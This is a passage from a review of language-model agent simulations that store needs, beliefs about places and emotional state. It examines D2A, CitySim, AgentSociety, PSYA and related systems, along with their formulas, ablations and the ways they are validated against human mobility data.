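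Alice's personality determines a target for each desire. If she is extremely sociable, her target for social connectivity is 9, and if she is only slightly sociable, it is 7. Each step covers about 20 minutes and runs as follows:

1. The program lowers each level by one with a certain probability, which also depends on her personality.
2. It turns the levels into sentences, because language models often have trouble interpreting bare numbers.
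3. The model proposes three activities, using these sentences, Alice's profile and her recent history.
4. For each activity, the model imagines how satisfied Alice would be afterwards.
5. The model picks the activity with the best imagined result.
6. A second role for the model, the environment controller, describes what happens. The model then sets the new levels, for example raising satiety to 8 after a light meal.

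In Humanoid Agents, each activity can raise a need's level by only one point, so characters need an hour of eating to recover from extreme hunger. In D2A, the model can raise the level more for a full meal than for a snack, but it can also raise it too much.

The measure of how well an agent meets its desires is called dissatisfaction:

dissatisfaction = sum over all desires of max(target − current level, 0)

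Suppose Alice has a social level of 3 and a target of 9, a joy level of 6 and a target of 8, and a satiety level of 9 and a target of 7. Her dissatisfaction from these three desires is 6 + 2 + 0 = 8. Satiety above its target doesn't offset the other shortfalls, so cooking another meal would leave the total at 8. A phone call that raised her social level to 5 and her joy to 7 would reduce the total to 5. D2A chooses an action by having the model compare the imagined results in words, without calculating this sum. The researchers use the formula afterwards to score the run.

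Wang, Chiu and Chiu gave all their characters the same rates of decline and listed this as a limitation, since an extrovert may get lonely faster. D2A adjusts both the rate and the target. The more recent simulator *PsyWorld* (2026) uses answers to personality questionnaires instead of adjectives. High stress makes a character's need for safety urgent sooner, and a low capacity for pleasure makes its level of pleasure fall faster.

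### The human-likeness comparison

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared D2A with three agents that don't store needs. ReAct reasons in writing before it acts, BabyAGI works through a prioritised list of tasks, and LLMob derives motives and likely activities from the character's profile. All four used Llama 3.1 70B, and each ran 15 times from the same starting conditions. Llama then rewrote the resulting lists of activities in a common style so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the comparison. GPT-4o compared the lists two at a time, 100 times for each pair of agents, and picked the more human-like one based on how natural, coherent and plausible each was.

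GPT-4o preferred D2A to ReAct in 85% of comparisons, to LLMob in 72% and to BabyAGI in 66%. When the other three were compared with one another, win rates were between 43% and 57%. The researchers report that GPT-4o mostly agreed with human judges. Each agent produced only 15 lists, so the 100 comparisons reuse the same material and are less informative than 100 separate runs, though the result against ReAct is still hard to dismiss.

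Judging by the activity logs, D2A may have succeeded partly by avoiding repetition. In a four-hour morning with LLMob, Alice takes four showers and spends much of the rest of the time reading the same stack of novels, a repetition similar to Klaus's three lunches in Smallville. Levels that rise when a desire is satisfied can prevent this, because repeating the activity then brings less benefit. That would make the agent's behavior more coherent. But GPT-4o gave one overall verdict on each pair, so the win rates don't show how much of D2A's advantage came from coherence and how much from activities that seemed more natural.

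### Scoring agents on levels they can't see

The other main result is that D2A ended with much lower dissatisfaction than the other agents when the desires started at random levels and each agent did three runs of eight steps. D2A also did best when the researchers moved Alice to a party in Central Park, with other characters to talk to and three extra desires (recognition, a sense of control and a sense of superiority).

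The comparison favored D2A, because only its prompt included the desire levels. The program tracked the desires for the other agents too, but left them out of the prompt. If Alice started the day well fed but very lonely, ReAct, without that information, might reasonably send her to make breakfast, which would not improve her score.

Wang, Chen and colleagues deliberately withheld the need levels from the other agents, to measure what D2A's own design contributes and to leave those agents' usual way of choosing activities intact. This makes sense for the human-likeness comparison, where the question is which complete system behaves more like a person, but less sense when the score is calculated from the hidden levels. An agent that can read the levels should beat agents that can't, so the eight-step test mainly confirms that Llama responds sensibly when told what Alice lacks. Adding the same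 sentences about her needs to ReAct's prompt would have shown whether the rest of D2A helps.

D2A had no clear advantage over the other agents in a second test. Every desire started at 5, as on a typical morning, so D2A had no unusual shortage to detect. Each agent again completed three runs, each of twelve steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that when all levels are moderate, almost any activity reduces dissatisfaction.

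Three people also planned a twelve-step morning for Alice, and their plans reduced dissatisfaction more than any agent's did. One of them had her brush her teeth, eat breakfast, video-call her friends, take a nap, answer email and make lunch. The researchers say these people received only a description of the house, although elsewhere in the paper human players get the same desire levels as D2A. If the people really didn't see the levels, common sense about mornings helped them more than seeing all eleven levels helped D2A. D2A came closest to the human results, but with three runs per agent, that isn't strong evidence that its behaviour was more human.

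The scoring is also somewhat circular. Llama predicts how each activity would affect Alice's desires, picks the activity with the best predicted effect, and then scores how much the desires have changed. An activity that Llama overrates is therefore more likely to be chosen and then more likely to be scored highly. In Humanoid Agents, similar overly high scoring meant that stocktaking was counted as company.

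### Needs and plans

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested parts of D2A separately. Without the sentences describing the levels, the agent took longer to satisfy its desires, so the wording matters as well as the numbers. The agent was also slower at first when it proposed only one activity per step, while proposing five kept its dissatisfaction fairly low throughout.

They then added a planner, which laid out the next few hours according to the current levels. Dissatisfaction rose slightly. The researchers think the agent stuck to its plan after its desires had changed, and that it couldn't predict which shortages would be largest several hours ahead. This run and the test of how many activities to propose each lasted 42 steps, about 14 simulated hours. They took so long to compute that the researchers don't report how much results varied between runs, and the small increase may be noise.

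If the result is real, it fits what Kinny and Georgeff found in Tileworld, where agents that finished their plans did badly when the world changed quickly. Alice's levels can change every 20 minutes and she has no work to do, so committing to a plan has a drawback and no benefit for her. The dissatisfaction score also includes no penalty for dropping a task halfway, so a shopkeeper who left the crates whenever a desire dipped could score very well. The result is a reason to leave out a planner when the aim is to keep needs satisfied, but not when the agent has work to do, such as running a shop.

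Later simulations of cities had to deal with this conflict because their characters have jobs. In *MobileCity* (2025), the needs of employed characters fall steadily from nine in the morning until six in the evening and recover after work, except for fullness, which rises at eight, noon and six, when the characters eat. Apart from meals, work generally takes priority over needs, however low they get. In *CitySim* (2025), each of the four needs falls at a fixed rate and has its own threshold. Hunger comes first, followed by safety, tiredness and loneliness, and a more important need can interrupt a plan once it falls below its threshold. Other designers have fitted their formulas for needs to records of where real people go, or had agents rank competing values instead of fixing the order in advance.

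### Are D2A's desires only text?

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) object that D2A's desires are "text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits". If that were true, D2A would be a prompt-only agent.

The objection is wrong about where the desires are kept. D2A stores each level as a number between steps, lowers it by a random rule that the model can't override, and carries the updated value into the next step. By default, the published code, *D2A*, looks up each number in a fixed table to find the matching sentence, so a social level of 3 always becomes "Somewhat isolated, occasional social engagements but still feeling disconnected". The code also has a setting for hidden desires, which the program tracks without mentioning them in the prompt, so they can't consist only of prompt text.

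*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) offers a useful test for this kind of dispute. A persona gives the model fixed information, whereas a stored mechanism changes with the agent's state according to an update rule that researchers can measure. D2A's prompts clearly change with the agent's state, since Alice's prompt after lunch differs from her prompt before it. Its update rule is only partly measurable, because the fall in a level follows a known probability but the rise depends on Llama's estimate of what a meal or a phone call is worth.

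Mikeda and Goertzel have a stronger argument if their point is about control. D2A's numbers can affect Alice's behaviour only through sentences in the prompt. If her social level is 0 and the model sends her to read alone for the fourth time, no code stops it. Humanoid Agents has slightly more control, because a program reopens the plan when a need falls low enough, but the model can still leave the plan unchanged.

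Their own design would give the program a larger role. It calculates an urge for each need:

urge = importance × f(target − current level)

Here f is a curve that can stay low for small shortfalls and rise sharply for large ones. D2A's formula treats three desires that are each one point short the same as one desire that is three points short, whereas this curve can give the single large shortfall more weight. The urges then help select a type of action, such as answering, asking for clarification or staying silent, before the model writes any text. Because this agent only holds conversations, its needs also differ from D2A's, and include competence, reducing uncertainty and staying on good terms with the user. Mikeda and Goertzel want the program to keep each need within an acceptable range instead of maximising it, so that the agent doesn't smother users with care. They haven't tested the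 design, so there is no evidence yet that it would control an agent better than D2A's sentences do.

In *PsyWorld*, the designers simulated people who stop socialising by setting the social level high and almost stopping it from falling, so that characters would hardly ever feel lonely. Rather than rely on that level alone, they also deleted social activities from the list of options and replaced the planning prompt with a version that left them out. Because they made these changes together, the simulation can't show whether the level alone would have kept the characters at home.

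## Needs modules tested against records of human movement

GPT-4o judged the days D2A simulated more human-like than those of agents without stored needs, but a list of activities can read well and still be unrealistic. Dinner with a friend sounds plausible whether the friend lives two kilometres away or sixty. Phones and GPS loggers record where real people go and when, so researchers can compare simulated days with real ones instead of relying on a judge's impression. *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation* (2026), a review, warns that language models usually produce plans and schedules, which can be plausible without yet amounting to plausible records of movement.

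### Measuring a day

Shao, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Planned-Behaviour Workflow Elicits Few-Shot Mobility Generation in LLMs*, define four measures that also appear in the main test of a needs module. The radius of gyration describes how widely a person moves around the centre of all their stops:

radius = √(average of the squared distances between each stop and the centre)

Suppose the records show a shopkeeper five times at home and five times at a shop 4 km away. Every stop is 2 km from the centre of these stops, so the radius is 2 km. If one of the shop stops were replaced by a stop in a town 30 km from home in the same direction, the radius would be 8.7 km. One badly chosen destination can therefore change the radius a great deal.

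The number of places visited per day counts each location once, while the number of intentions per day counts every activity, including those at places already visited. A day spent at home, the shop, a café, the shop again and then home has three places and five intentions.

For these three measures, researchers compare the distribution among real people (P) with the distribution among agents (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

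divergence = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap at all. If half of real people visit two places a day and half visit three, while 90% of agents visit two and 10% visit three, the divergence is about 0.10.

The remaining measure, intention error, compares an agent's day with the typical day of a person with the same profile, one half-hour at a time. Shao and colleagues build this typical day by majority vote over a week. If someone eats at noon on five days and works at noon on two, the typical day has them eating at noon. The error is the share of half-hours in which the agent is doing something else. It measures timing as well as order, because an agent that does everything in the right order but an hour late makes an error at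 every change of activity. Departing from routine also raises the error. A real person who plays football only on Tuesdays would show errors when compared with their own typical day, so a very low error could mean that an agent is more regular than people are.

### Hunger by formula, loneliness by estimate

In *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025) used these measures to test agents with separate modules for motivation, planning and learning. The agents run in AgentSociety, a simulator built for populations of more than 10,000 agents (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *AgentSociety*).

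Here a high level means an urgent need. Hunger and fatigue follow a formula:

need now = min(maximum, need before + natural increase − amount satisfied by the last action)

If hunger starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 every half-hour, it reaches 0.8 after four hours, and a meal worth 0.6 brings it down to 0.2. Safety and social needs change only in response to events:

need now = min(maximum, need before + effects of the agent's own actions + effects of outside events)

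The language model estimates each effect from the agent's profile, its memories and the event, so it might raise the social need after a rejection. Under this formula, an agent that spends a week alone without incident never gets lonelier, whereas the social level in Humanoid Agents falls with time. The division between formula and estimate may also not be strict, because the published prompt for updating needs has the model return new values for hunger and fatigue too, which could override the formula.

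Once a need becomes active, the model proposes several actions and scores each from 0 to 1 on three points taken from the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. These are how much the agent likes the action (attitude), how far other people would approve (norm), and how feasible it is (control). The program combines them and picks the action with the highest total:

score = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × norm + w₃ × control

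In Yan and colleagues' example, a hungry agent can cook at home (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), order a delivery (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) or go to a restaurant (0.6, 0.7, 0.5). With equal weights, cooking scores highest at 0.80, against 0.67 for delivery and 0.60 for the restaurant. If control, the third score, had more than 60% of the weight and the other two shared the rest equally, the agent would order a delivery. Once an option is chosen, the model writes out the steps, such as leaving the office and buying groceries. Code determines more of the choice than in D2A, but the model still supplies all the scores.

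### The version without needs

Yan and colleagues compared the agents with 159 records of people's movements in Beijing over seven days. They also ran a version without the motivation module and compared both versions with five generators of movement data that don't use a language model. Act2Loc, the best of the five, learns sequences of activities from data and uses a separate rule to choose places.

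| Measure (lower is better) | Full system | Without motivation | Ratio | Act2Loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of gyration | 0.023 | 0.371 | 16.1 | 0.024 |
| Places per day | 0.038 | 0.433 | 11.4 | 0.042 |
| Intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.171 | 2.3 | 0.131 |
| Intention error | 0.094 | 0.392 | 4.2 | 0.391 |

The full system gets about 4.5 of the day's 48 half-hours wrong, and the reduced version about 19. According to the paper's abstract, removing a module raises errors by 1.5 to 3.2 times, but only the ratio for intentions per day falls in that range. The introduction puts the increase for mobility at up to ten times, but two of the ratios exceed that.

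A bigger problem is that Yan and colleagues describe the reduced version only as "lacking the motivation mechanism" and don't say what it had in place of needs. The planner's first prompt contains the agent's current need and an instruction to propose actions that would satisfy it. If the need was left blank in the reduced version, the experiment tested a planner without its main input. It would be fairer to replace the need with a description of the person's routine, or simply to ask the planner what the person would do next.

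Results from Shao and colleagues suggest that the reduced version lost more than its needs. They also simulated residents of Beijing, using GPT-4-turbo without any stored needs. When the model scheduled a day and picked every location itself from a list, the divergence for radius was 0.113. It fell to 0.029 when the model chose only the activities and a "gravity" rule chose the places:

attraction of a place = density of places at that distance / distance^2.5

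Plain prompting came much closer to real movement than Yan and colleagues' reduced version, and a simple rule about distance removed most of the remaining error. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same records. Still, it seems unlikely that an agent needs a hunger level to avoid travelling unrealistic distances.

Shao and colleagues' own method, CoPB, has the model describe a person's preferences and routine, rate how likely each next activity is, and choose one. With the gravity rule, it scored 0.019 for radius, 0.029 for places and 0.071 for intentions per day, slightly better than Yan and colleagues' full system on all three. Its intention error was 0.194, about twice that of Yan and colleagues' system. That gap is the best sign that stored needs improve a schedule, although Yan and colleagues didn't run CoPB on their 159 records. CoPB's intention error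 doubled to 0.384 when Shao and colleagues removed the step about preferences, so leaving out one piece of a prompt can raise the error as much as the missing motivation module appeared to.

*MotiveMob* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner ablation of a system that names a motive without storing a need. At each step, one trained model predicts why the person will move next, choosing from 11 labels such as work or shopping, and another predicts where and when. The reduced version predicts the next place and time directly from the same information. On check-in data from Tokyo, removing the motive raised the error in the time between check-ins by about 45%, and the error in the hourly pattern of activities by 30% to 41%. The joint distribution of times and locations changed by only 2.6% on average. Motives mainly affected what people did and when, and had little effect on where they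 went. In Yan and colleagues' ablation, where the agents went changed most, which again suggests that something else went wrong there.

Yan and colleagues also tested how agents turn needs into actions by removing the planning module while keeping social needs the same. Social visits made up 15.4% of trips in data from New York, 12.3% for the full agents and 23.3% for the agents without planning. The last figure was higher because those agents travelled to meet people when a call would have been enough. Agents with a realistic level of loneliness can therefore still behave unrealistically if they don't plan.

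### CitySim's beliefs about places

CitySim, which also runs on AgentSociety, adds long-term goals and beliefs about places to its four needs. The language model sets each need between 0 and 1 every morning, based on the agent's demographics and the time. The thresholds for interrupting a plan are 0.3 for hunger and energy and 0.2 for safety and social contact. Because of the morning reset, a neglected need doesn't build up from day to day, so an agent that was very lonely on Tuesday evening can start Wednesday with a normal social level.

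The planner first schedules fixed activities such as sleep and work, then meals and washing. It leaves the remaining time empty. When the agent reaches an empty period, the model chooses one of three activities, much as D2A does.

After each visit, the model rates the place for price, atmosphere, satisfaction and convenience, and the program updates its stored belief:

new belief = K × latest rating + (1 − K) × old belief

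K is large when the agent knows little about a place and shrinks with every visit. With *CitySim*'s settings, K starts at 0.56, so a first rating of 0.9 moves a neutral belief of 0.5 to 0.72, and a second 0.9 moves it only to 0.79. Beliefs also drift 3% of the way back to neutral every day, so the agent's high opinion of a good café fades halfway to neutral in about three weeks.

The average belief b helps to determine where the agent goes:

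attraction = b / distance^(1 + 2(b − 0.5))

This formula appears to get the effect of distance backwards. A higher belief also raises the exponent, so attraction falls faster with distance for places the agent likes. If the distance is in kilometres, a café rated 0.9 is less attractive than one rated 0.5 once both are more than about two kilometres away. At ten kilometres, even a café rated 0.1 is more attractive than both. A minus sign in the exponent would give the expected effect, with people travelling further for places they like.

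Long-term goals are stored as text, which the model revises every month or after a major event such as a change of job. The revisions take into account how much of the day the agent's needs were above their thresholds, whether its income was below 90% of its expenses, and whether it had met fewer than three people in a week.

*CitySim* reports good agreement with real data for 1,000 simulated residents of Tokyo. Over two months, each age group divided its time between work, housework and other activities in proportions close to those in the 2021 national survey. Trips per hour followed the real commuting peaks on weekdays and leisure peaks at weekends. Crowds formed in the right parts of the Shibuya district, although small streets had too few people. The agents were less successful at answering a well-being survey for the people they represented. They scored 0.36 on an accuracy measure where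 1 is perfect, compared with 0.28 for AgentSociety and 0.45 for a conventional statistical model trained on people's activities and locations.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of needs. Commuting peaks, for instance, may come from the fixed blocks for work. The paper includes an ablation, but only GPT-4o scored it, rating human-likeness on a five-point scale. Removing needs lowered the score for daily activities from 4.37 to 3.55, the largest drop from removing any module, and the score for movement from 4.14 to 3.73. Removing any of the other four modules lowered the movement score by a similar amount (to between 3.72 and 3.88), which suggests that GPT-4o responded to a general loss of detail. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the paper acknowledges that a judge from the same model family may favour its own style.

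### A rebuilt CitySim in Paris and Shanghai

According to the survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), no one has quantitatively checked the movements produced by at least one other simulator. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), Santos, Viana and Silva ran the most thorough independent test so far, covering both AgentSociety and CitySim. CitySim's code is not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description, including its planning, beliefs, goals and choice of destinations.

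The researchers used GPS records and travel diaries from 3,337 residents of Greater Paris over seven days, and phone locations from 58,502 people in Shanghai over ten days. From each dataset they selected about 500 people with a stable home and workplace, and assigned those homes and workplaces to the same number of agents. They ran each simulator three times per city on Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model. For Shanghai, they also compared the original sample with 500 other real people, which is valuable because it shows how much two groups of real people differ by chance.

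Most of the scores are Wasserstein distances, which give the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the real distribution. These are the results for Shanghai:

| Difference from the real sample | AgentSociety | CitySim | Other real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip distance | 8.7 km | 4.0 km | 0.5 km |
| Radius of gyration | 4.3 km | 4.9 km | 1.0 km |
| Trip duration | 9.3 min | 19.3 min | 0.3 min |
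| Length of stay | 4.8 h | 36.4 h | 0.3 h |
| Shape of daily routes (divergence) | 0.061 | 0.330 | 0.005 |

Both simulators produced many short trips and few long ones, as real people do, but the distances were far off. In Paris, CitySim's errors in trip distance (7.5 km) and radius (3.5 km) were about half of AgentSociety's (14.8 and 7.3 km). CitySim's errors in length of stay were much larger than AgentSociety's in both cities, and in Paris they varied enormously between runs. AgentSociety stores needs and draws on Ajzen's theory much as Yan and colleagues' agents do, but it did not reproduce the near-perfect radius those agents achieved in Beijing. This isn't an exact replication, because the cities, language model and scoring all differed.

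Some failures occur even when the needs module records the right need. Santos and colleagues found that AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, whether or not it served food. In the Paris map data, 57% of the listed places were benches, bicycle racks, bins, recycling points or post boxes, so the trip could be pointless. The researchers fixed this in their version of CitySim, which reduced the errors in trip length. But CitySim's goals and hobbies caused a different problem. An agent might search for something too specific, such as a bird-spotting site when the map listed only parks, and these searches led to long decisions and more time at home.

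The remaining errors also involve timing, even though simulating needs that build up through the day should help with it. Agents in Paris tended to visit the right areas, but the busiest time in an area was often 3 to 12 hours off. AgentSociety matched the overall mix of activities well (a divergence of 0.030) but was less accurate about which activity followed which (0.113). CitySim did worse on both, at 0.088 and 0.241.

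Neither simulator reproduced the flows of people between areas. Santos and colleagues divided the map into hexagons, counted the trips between each pair, and calculated the overlap:

overlap = 2 × (sum of the smaller count for each pair) / (all real trips + all simulated trips)

Identical flows would score 1. For the largest hexagons in Shanghai, AgentSociety scored 0.14 and CitySim 0.05. The other real people scored only 0.30, because 500 people are too few to cover most routes, so AgentSociety reached almost half of a realistic score.

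We can't tell from the study whether the needs helped, because the researchers didn't test a version without them. The test may also have been unfair to CitySim. The researchers used a different language model from the original, had a model infer the agents' personalities instead of using survey answers, and probably copied an apparent error in the distance formula. They also turned off the social network, so an agent with a low social level had no friends to visit. The runs were too short for CitySim's monthly revision of goals to matter. Better maps might also improve the results. Adding about 179,000 places from another source raised the map's correlation with an official French list of facilities from 0.55 to 0.80, but Santos and colleagues didn't report a new simulation with the improved map.

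### Population patterns and individual steadiness

A population of agents can match the real distributions even if no agent behaves like a consistent person. Suppose that in each of two towns, about half the residents go to the gym on any given day. In one town the same people go every day, while in the other everyone decides by tossing a coin each morning. The distribution of places visited per day can be identical in the two towns, so a perfect score on that measure wouldn't distinguish steady agents from erratic ones.

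Predictability is more informative about individuals. It estimates how often an ideal forecaster could guess a person's next location from their past movements. In Paris it was 47% for real people, 54% for AgentSociety and 60% for CitySim, so both sets of agents were more predictable than real people. In Shanghai it was 67% for real people, 50% for AgentSociety and 69% for CitySim. Some of the regularity in the Shanghai data may come from an earlier step that filled gaps with a person's usual home or workplace. More predictable agents are not necessarily more realistic, and they may not be pursuing their goals. In most runs, Santos and colleagues found a few agents that stayed at home for nearly the whole simulation, and the classification placed these agents among the people with the strongest routines.

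Location records also provide little evidence about goals. They can show that a shopkeeper was in the shop from nine until six, but not whether the shelves were full by the end or whether an agent that left for lunch went back to the same crate. To test whether agents resume interrupted tasks, researchers would have to log each interruption and the unfinished task, then count how often the agent returned to the task with and without the needs module. The Paris travel diaries could provide a rough human comparison because they record the purpose of each trip, which shows how often people go back to work after a meal.

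## Emotion and mood as stored state

A stored need falls over time even if nothing happens, whereas an emotion usually responds to an event. Humanoid Agents keeps an emotion label for each character alongside its five needs. Other designs store emotion as numbers that outlast the event and affect what the agent does next. Smallville has no such numbers. If someone insults a shopkeeper there, the program records the insult as a sentence in the memory stream, and the shopkeeper stays angry only if the program retrieves that sentence and the model uses it.

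### From event to mood

Appraisal turns an event into an emotion by judging what the event means for the agent. *An Appraisal-Based Chain-of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* (Croissant, Schofield and colleagues, 2023) lists things people judge, such as whether the event matters to their goals, how certain it is, who caused it and whether they can cope with it. Two people can therefore react differently to the same event. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its version of Smallville, in which the grocer Tom Moreno and the pharmacist John Lin discuss a rumour that Sam Moore will run for mayor. Tom dislikes Sam and enjoys complaining about him, while John worries that Sam will disrupt the shop's suppliers. By the end of the conversation, Tom is happier and John is less happy.

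Most of these programs store an emotion as three numbers between −1 and 1. Pleasure (or valence) is how pleasant the feeling is, arousal is how energetic it is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, use these values, among others:

| Emotion | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
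| Happiness | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sadness | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Fear | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |

Anger and fear are almost equally unpleasant and agitated, so dominance is what separates them.

The values come from ALMA, a model Gebhard published in 2005 that many later systems copy. It has three layers: emotions, which are brief reactions to events; moods, which last much longer; and personality, which hardly changes. Each emotion shifts the mood a little before it fades, and the mood then affects later emotions. According to *Nadine* (2024), which describes a social robot built this way, people are less likely to feel strong emotions that don't match their mood. One event usually doesn't change a mood much. In *Expressing social attitudes in virtual agents for social training games* (2014), the designers of a simulated job interview had the virtual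 recruiter's mood turn hostile after five rounds of anger.

To make feelings fade, Fu and colleagues use a half-life:

level now = earlier level × 2^(−time passed / half-life)

The emotion values have a half-life of two hours. Tom's pleasure is 0.72 after the conversation, so it would fall to 0.36 two hours later if nothing else happened. Each character has one fading state instead of separate layers for emotion and mood.

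### A failed job interview

Suppose the shopkeeper interviews for a job managing a supermarket and hears at ten in the morning that someone else got it. The rejection is certain, it blocks a goal, and the shopkeeper can't do anything about it, so the appraisal produces sadness, with a pleasure value of −0.6. At two in the afternoon a friend suggests going for coffee, which on its own would produce happiness, with a pleasure value of 0.4.

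If the program stores no mood, it calculates each emotion from the latest event alone. So at two o'clock the prompt describes the shopkeeper as happy, regardless of the earlier rejection.

A program with a lasting mood could use two more rules:

new mood = old mood + 0.5 × (emotion − old mood)

feeling = new emotion + current mood

The rejection lowers the mood from 0 to −0.30. If the mood has a half-life of four hours, it is −0.15 by two o'clock, and the invitation produces a feeling of 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. The shopkeeper is pleased but subdued, even though the sadness faded long before.

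The rejection may still be in the agent's history in both versions, so a good model could write a subdued reply without a mood number. Models also retain some emotion while they write. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found traces of a user's emotion in the activations of two small models hundreds of tokens into a reply, with anger and fear lasting longest. A stored mood should therefore matter most when the event has dropped out of the prompt, or when many small events have added up.

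A mood can also last too long. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) tracked a stored mood through a 25-turn conversation that turned hostile at turn 6 and friendly again at turn 14. The mood had momentum, so it tended to keep moving in the same direction. With moderate momentum, the mood's pleasure value became positive again in all five runs, but with high momentum it never did.

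Subaharan also reports that agents with the simplest kind of stored mood always recovered, while agents without a stored mood never did. But at the setting used, each new reading completely replaces the old mood, so the mood lasts no longer than it would without storage. The difference in recovery probably comes from putting the reading into the prompt. The experiment also measured only the stored number, which a word-list program calculated from the dialogue, and did not test whether the agent behaved more consistently.

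### Chain-of-emotion

Croissant and colleagues built one of the first language-model agents with a stored emotion. Before each reply, their program prompts the model to describe how the character feels and why. The program saves this description and includes it with the earlier ones in the prompt for the reply. It stores emotions only as text, with no numbers and no rule for making them fade.

GPT-3.5 first took a 42-question test on which emotion a situation would cause. It got 24 right when it answered each question separately, 31 when it could see its earlier answers, and 35 when it also appraised the situation before answering.

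Then 30 people played a short game in which they broke up with a character called Chibitea. Each person played three versions: plain prompting without memory, prompting with the conversation history, and the full chain-of-emotion. On a seven-point scale, players rated the naturalness of the character's reactions 4.4, 4.9 and 5.7 in those versions, respectively, and its sensitivity to others' feelings 5.1, 5.4 and 6.3. Only one of the other 10 questions, whether the character reacted to the player's input, showed a significant difference, and there chain-of-emotion differed only from the version without memory. Players did not rate the character significantly differently on how human-like, warm or competent it was. With 12 questions and p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, one or more of the three significant results could easily be due to chance. A breakup that lasts six exchanges is also too short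 to show whether an emotion persists.

### How PSYA chooses what to do

Dong and colleagues' agent, PSYA, runs on Llama 3 70B and uses all three of ALMA's layers. It stores six emotions as levels from 0 to 1, a mood as a point on the three axes, and a personality as scores on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists commonly use. Personality sets the starting mood, for example:

pleasure = 0.21 × extraversion + 0.59 × agreeableness + 0.19 × neuroticism

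The last term looks wrong, because it gives a more neurotic character a more pleasant mood. It would make sense if the score measured emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

To update the mood, the program averages the positions of the current emotions, weighted by their strength. If the shopkeeper's sadness is 0.6 and fear is 0.2, the average pleasure is:

(0.6 × −0.60 + 0.2 × −0.64) / 0.8 = −0.61

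A mood weaker than this average moves towards it, and a stronger mood moves further in the same direction, so a mildly sad event makes a very low mood worse. Emotions and moods both fade with time.

The program then calculates a priority for the current task, the lowest need and the strongest emotion:

if the highest priority is above a threshold: act on it

otherwise: follow the schedule

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and after the rejection the shopkeeper's priorities are 0.5 for stocktaking, 0.3 for hunger and 0.8 for sadness. Sadness has the highest priority and exceeds the threshold, so the shopkeeper might put down the stock list and visit a friend. Once sadness falls to 0.55, no priority exceeds the threshold and the shopkeeper goes back to the schedule. If the stocktaking were urgent enough to score 0.9, the shopkeeper would carry on with it despite being sad.

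This rule gives code more control than it has in Humanoid Agents, where the model decides whether a low need should change the plan. But Dong and colleagues don't report the threshold or the other settings, so we can't tell how often emotions interrupt work. The rule also doesn't record which task the agent left unfinished. PSYA does have a memo for agreements with other characters, such as having dinner together, and a new entry prompts the agent to adjust its schedule. The experiments don't test the memo separately.

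Another part of PSYA lets the agent think without an immediate goal. The agent can imagine past or future scenes, let its thoughts wander, or reflect on itself. In self-reflection, it considers which words describe its personality and what other characters may be thinking.

### Three scenes scored by three raters

Because of the cost, Dong and colleagues ran their full-day simulation of eight characters only with the complete system. They compared versions of the system in three scenes: a job interview, a confession and a coffee tasting. Three raters scored the characters' behaviour from 0 to 5. The baseline was equivalent to Generative Agents, and four intermediate versions each added one module to it.

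| Version | Natural emotions | Consistent persona | Varied behaviour | Credible behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents baseline | 3.65 | 3.46 | 2.73 | 4.21 |
| With emotion and mood | 4.36 | 3.67 | 2.88 | 4.37 |
| With imagined scenes | 3.82 | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.42 |
| With self-reflection | 3.70 | 4.83 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| With mind-wandering | 3.78 | 3.50 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Full PSYA | 4.41 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.57 |

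The emotion module raised persona consistency by 0.21 points, while self-reflection raised it by 1.37. The full system scored the same as self-reflection alone, so there is no sign that stored emotion improved consistency once the agent reflected on itself. This makes sense because reflecting on which words describe its personality gives the agent a fresh statement of its persona, and even simple restatements reduced persona drift in Leins and colleagues' experiment.

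The emotion module mainly made emotions more natural. After a failed confession, characters without it soon became cheerful again, while those with it stayed upset longer. A lasting mood could lower persona consistency if raters think an outgoing character who avoids people after a rejection is acting out of character.

Dong and colleagues used graduate students from their own laboratory as raters and chose the three whose scores agreed best, so the reported agreement (Cronbach's alpha above 0.7) is probably higher than it would be for other raters. The paper doesn't give significance tests for these scores. A gap of 1.37 is large on a five-point scale, but the gap of 0.21 may be noise.

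### Storing a mood or remembering the event

Fu and colleagues tested emotional continuity more directly, by scoring whether a character's emotional stance stayed coherent within and between conversations. They ran 25 characters for 12 simulated hours and compared Sentipolis with Generative Agents. With GPT-5.2, one judge model scored Generative Agents 2.1 out of 10 for continuity and Sentipolis 6.7, and the other two judges' scores also rose by a large margin. With Grok the gains were smaller, and one judge's score fell slightly. With GPT-4o mini, continuity improved but all three judges rated the characters less believable, perhaps because the smaller model exaggerated the emotions in its prompt.

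In an ablation on another model, Kimi K2, disconnecting the stored emotion from memory and dialogue lowered the continuity score by 1.72 points. Leaving the emotion connected but giving the model bare coordinates instead of a description lowered it by 1.94. Stopping emotions from fading did not reduce continuity, but it made characters 1.22 points less believable. (The caption of the results table defines the differences the other way round, but only this reading fits the paper's discussion.) The description also draws on the character's profile and recent memories, so some of the benefit may come from reminding the model what happened.

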